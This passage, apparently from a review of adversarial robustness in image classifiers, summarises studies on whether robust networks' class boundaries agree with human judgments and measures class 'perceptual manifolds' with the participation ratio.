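An ordinary version of LPIPS could not distinguish the two kinds of picture, so the method uses a version based on an adversarially trained network. It resisted attacks better than earlier methods at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255. However, it uses the network's own labels in place of people's, and the tests did not check whether the network changes its label when people would change theirs.

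### Images on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They made images on which two networks confidently disagreed by using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 130 numbers, which the image generator BigGAN turned into a picture. Adjusting these numbers instead of pixels kept the images fairly natural. The algorithm needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

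With four networks, eight classes and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, choosing between the two networks' answers and stating whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

The four targeted networks each agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), partly because of how the test was designed. The two networks compared in each trial always gave opposite answers, and people had to side with one of them, so the average agreement had to be 50%. The test still allowed one network to do better than its rivals, but none did. In a simulation where one network's boundaries matched people's, that network agreed with people about 86% of the time. The real networks stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed, and on choices that people were certain about.

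The 17 robust networks not used to make the images are a better guide to the general level of agreement. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, all below the agreement between people. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not match people significantly better or worse.

The study therefore shows that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like classes. It had no ordinary networks for comparison, so it can't show that robust training makes classes less human-like. Its images were also not slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training specifies a network's answers only near the training pictures, and Reznik and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly determine where boundaries should lie elsewhere. A network can therefore come to classify images close to photographs more as people do, and still disagree with people about images further away.

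### Classes that contain too many pictures

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of all pictures that a network confidently puts in a class that class's perceptual manifold. They blame excess sensitivity on these sets being too large. Their size also amounts to excess invariance, because the network gives the same answer to pictures that people would never group together.

They measure how many directions a set extends in with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the pictures along perpendicular directions, it is

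(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a ratio of 4/2 = 2. With variances of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.21/1.01 ≈ 1.2, because the second direction contributes little. The same measure gives the 3,060 dimensions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs of one class scored about 20. CLIP scored over 135,000 even when the "class" was a string of random letters. Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment".

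A simple model links these dimensions to distance. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10 pictures have an average squared L2 distance of 3,072/6 = 512. If one picture can move freely within a large set of d dimensions, moving it can remove the difference in those directions, which reduces the squared distance to about (3,072 − d)/6. In the paper's simulation, the squared distance was about 500 for sets with few dimensions and about 50 for sets that filled the whole space.

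The 18 real CIFAR-10 networks followed the same trend. The fewer dimensions their sets had, the more a random noise image had to change to enter them. Most samples from the sets looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks looked like real objects. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, recognizable horses, dogs and deer came from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, all the samples looked like noise, and the lowest participation ratio was 1,397.

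On this measure, robust training reduces excess invariance instead of increasing it. This does not contradict the MNIST results, because the measure covers the whole space of pictures and most of the samples belong to the garbage class. A robust network can label less noise as a "3" than an ordinary network does, and still give that label to more of the redrawn digits close to a real 3.

Requiring every sample to reach 90% confidence may bias the comparison between networks. That level is normal for an ordinary network, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in pictures they label correctly. The samples from robust networks are therefore unusually strong examples of their class, which could make those networks' sets look smaller.

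Dimension also can't explain all of the remaining vulnerability, at least in the simple model. Reducing d from 250, as in the most robust networks, to 10, as in real photographs, would raise the squared distance only from about 470 to 510.
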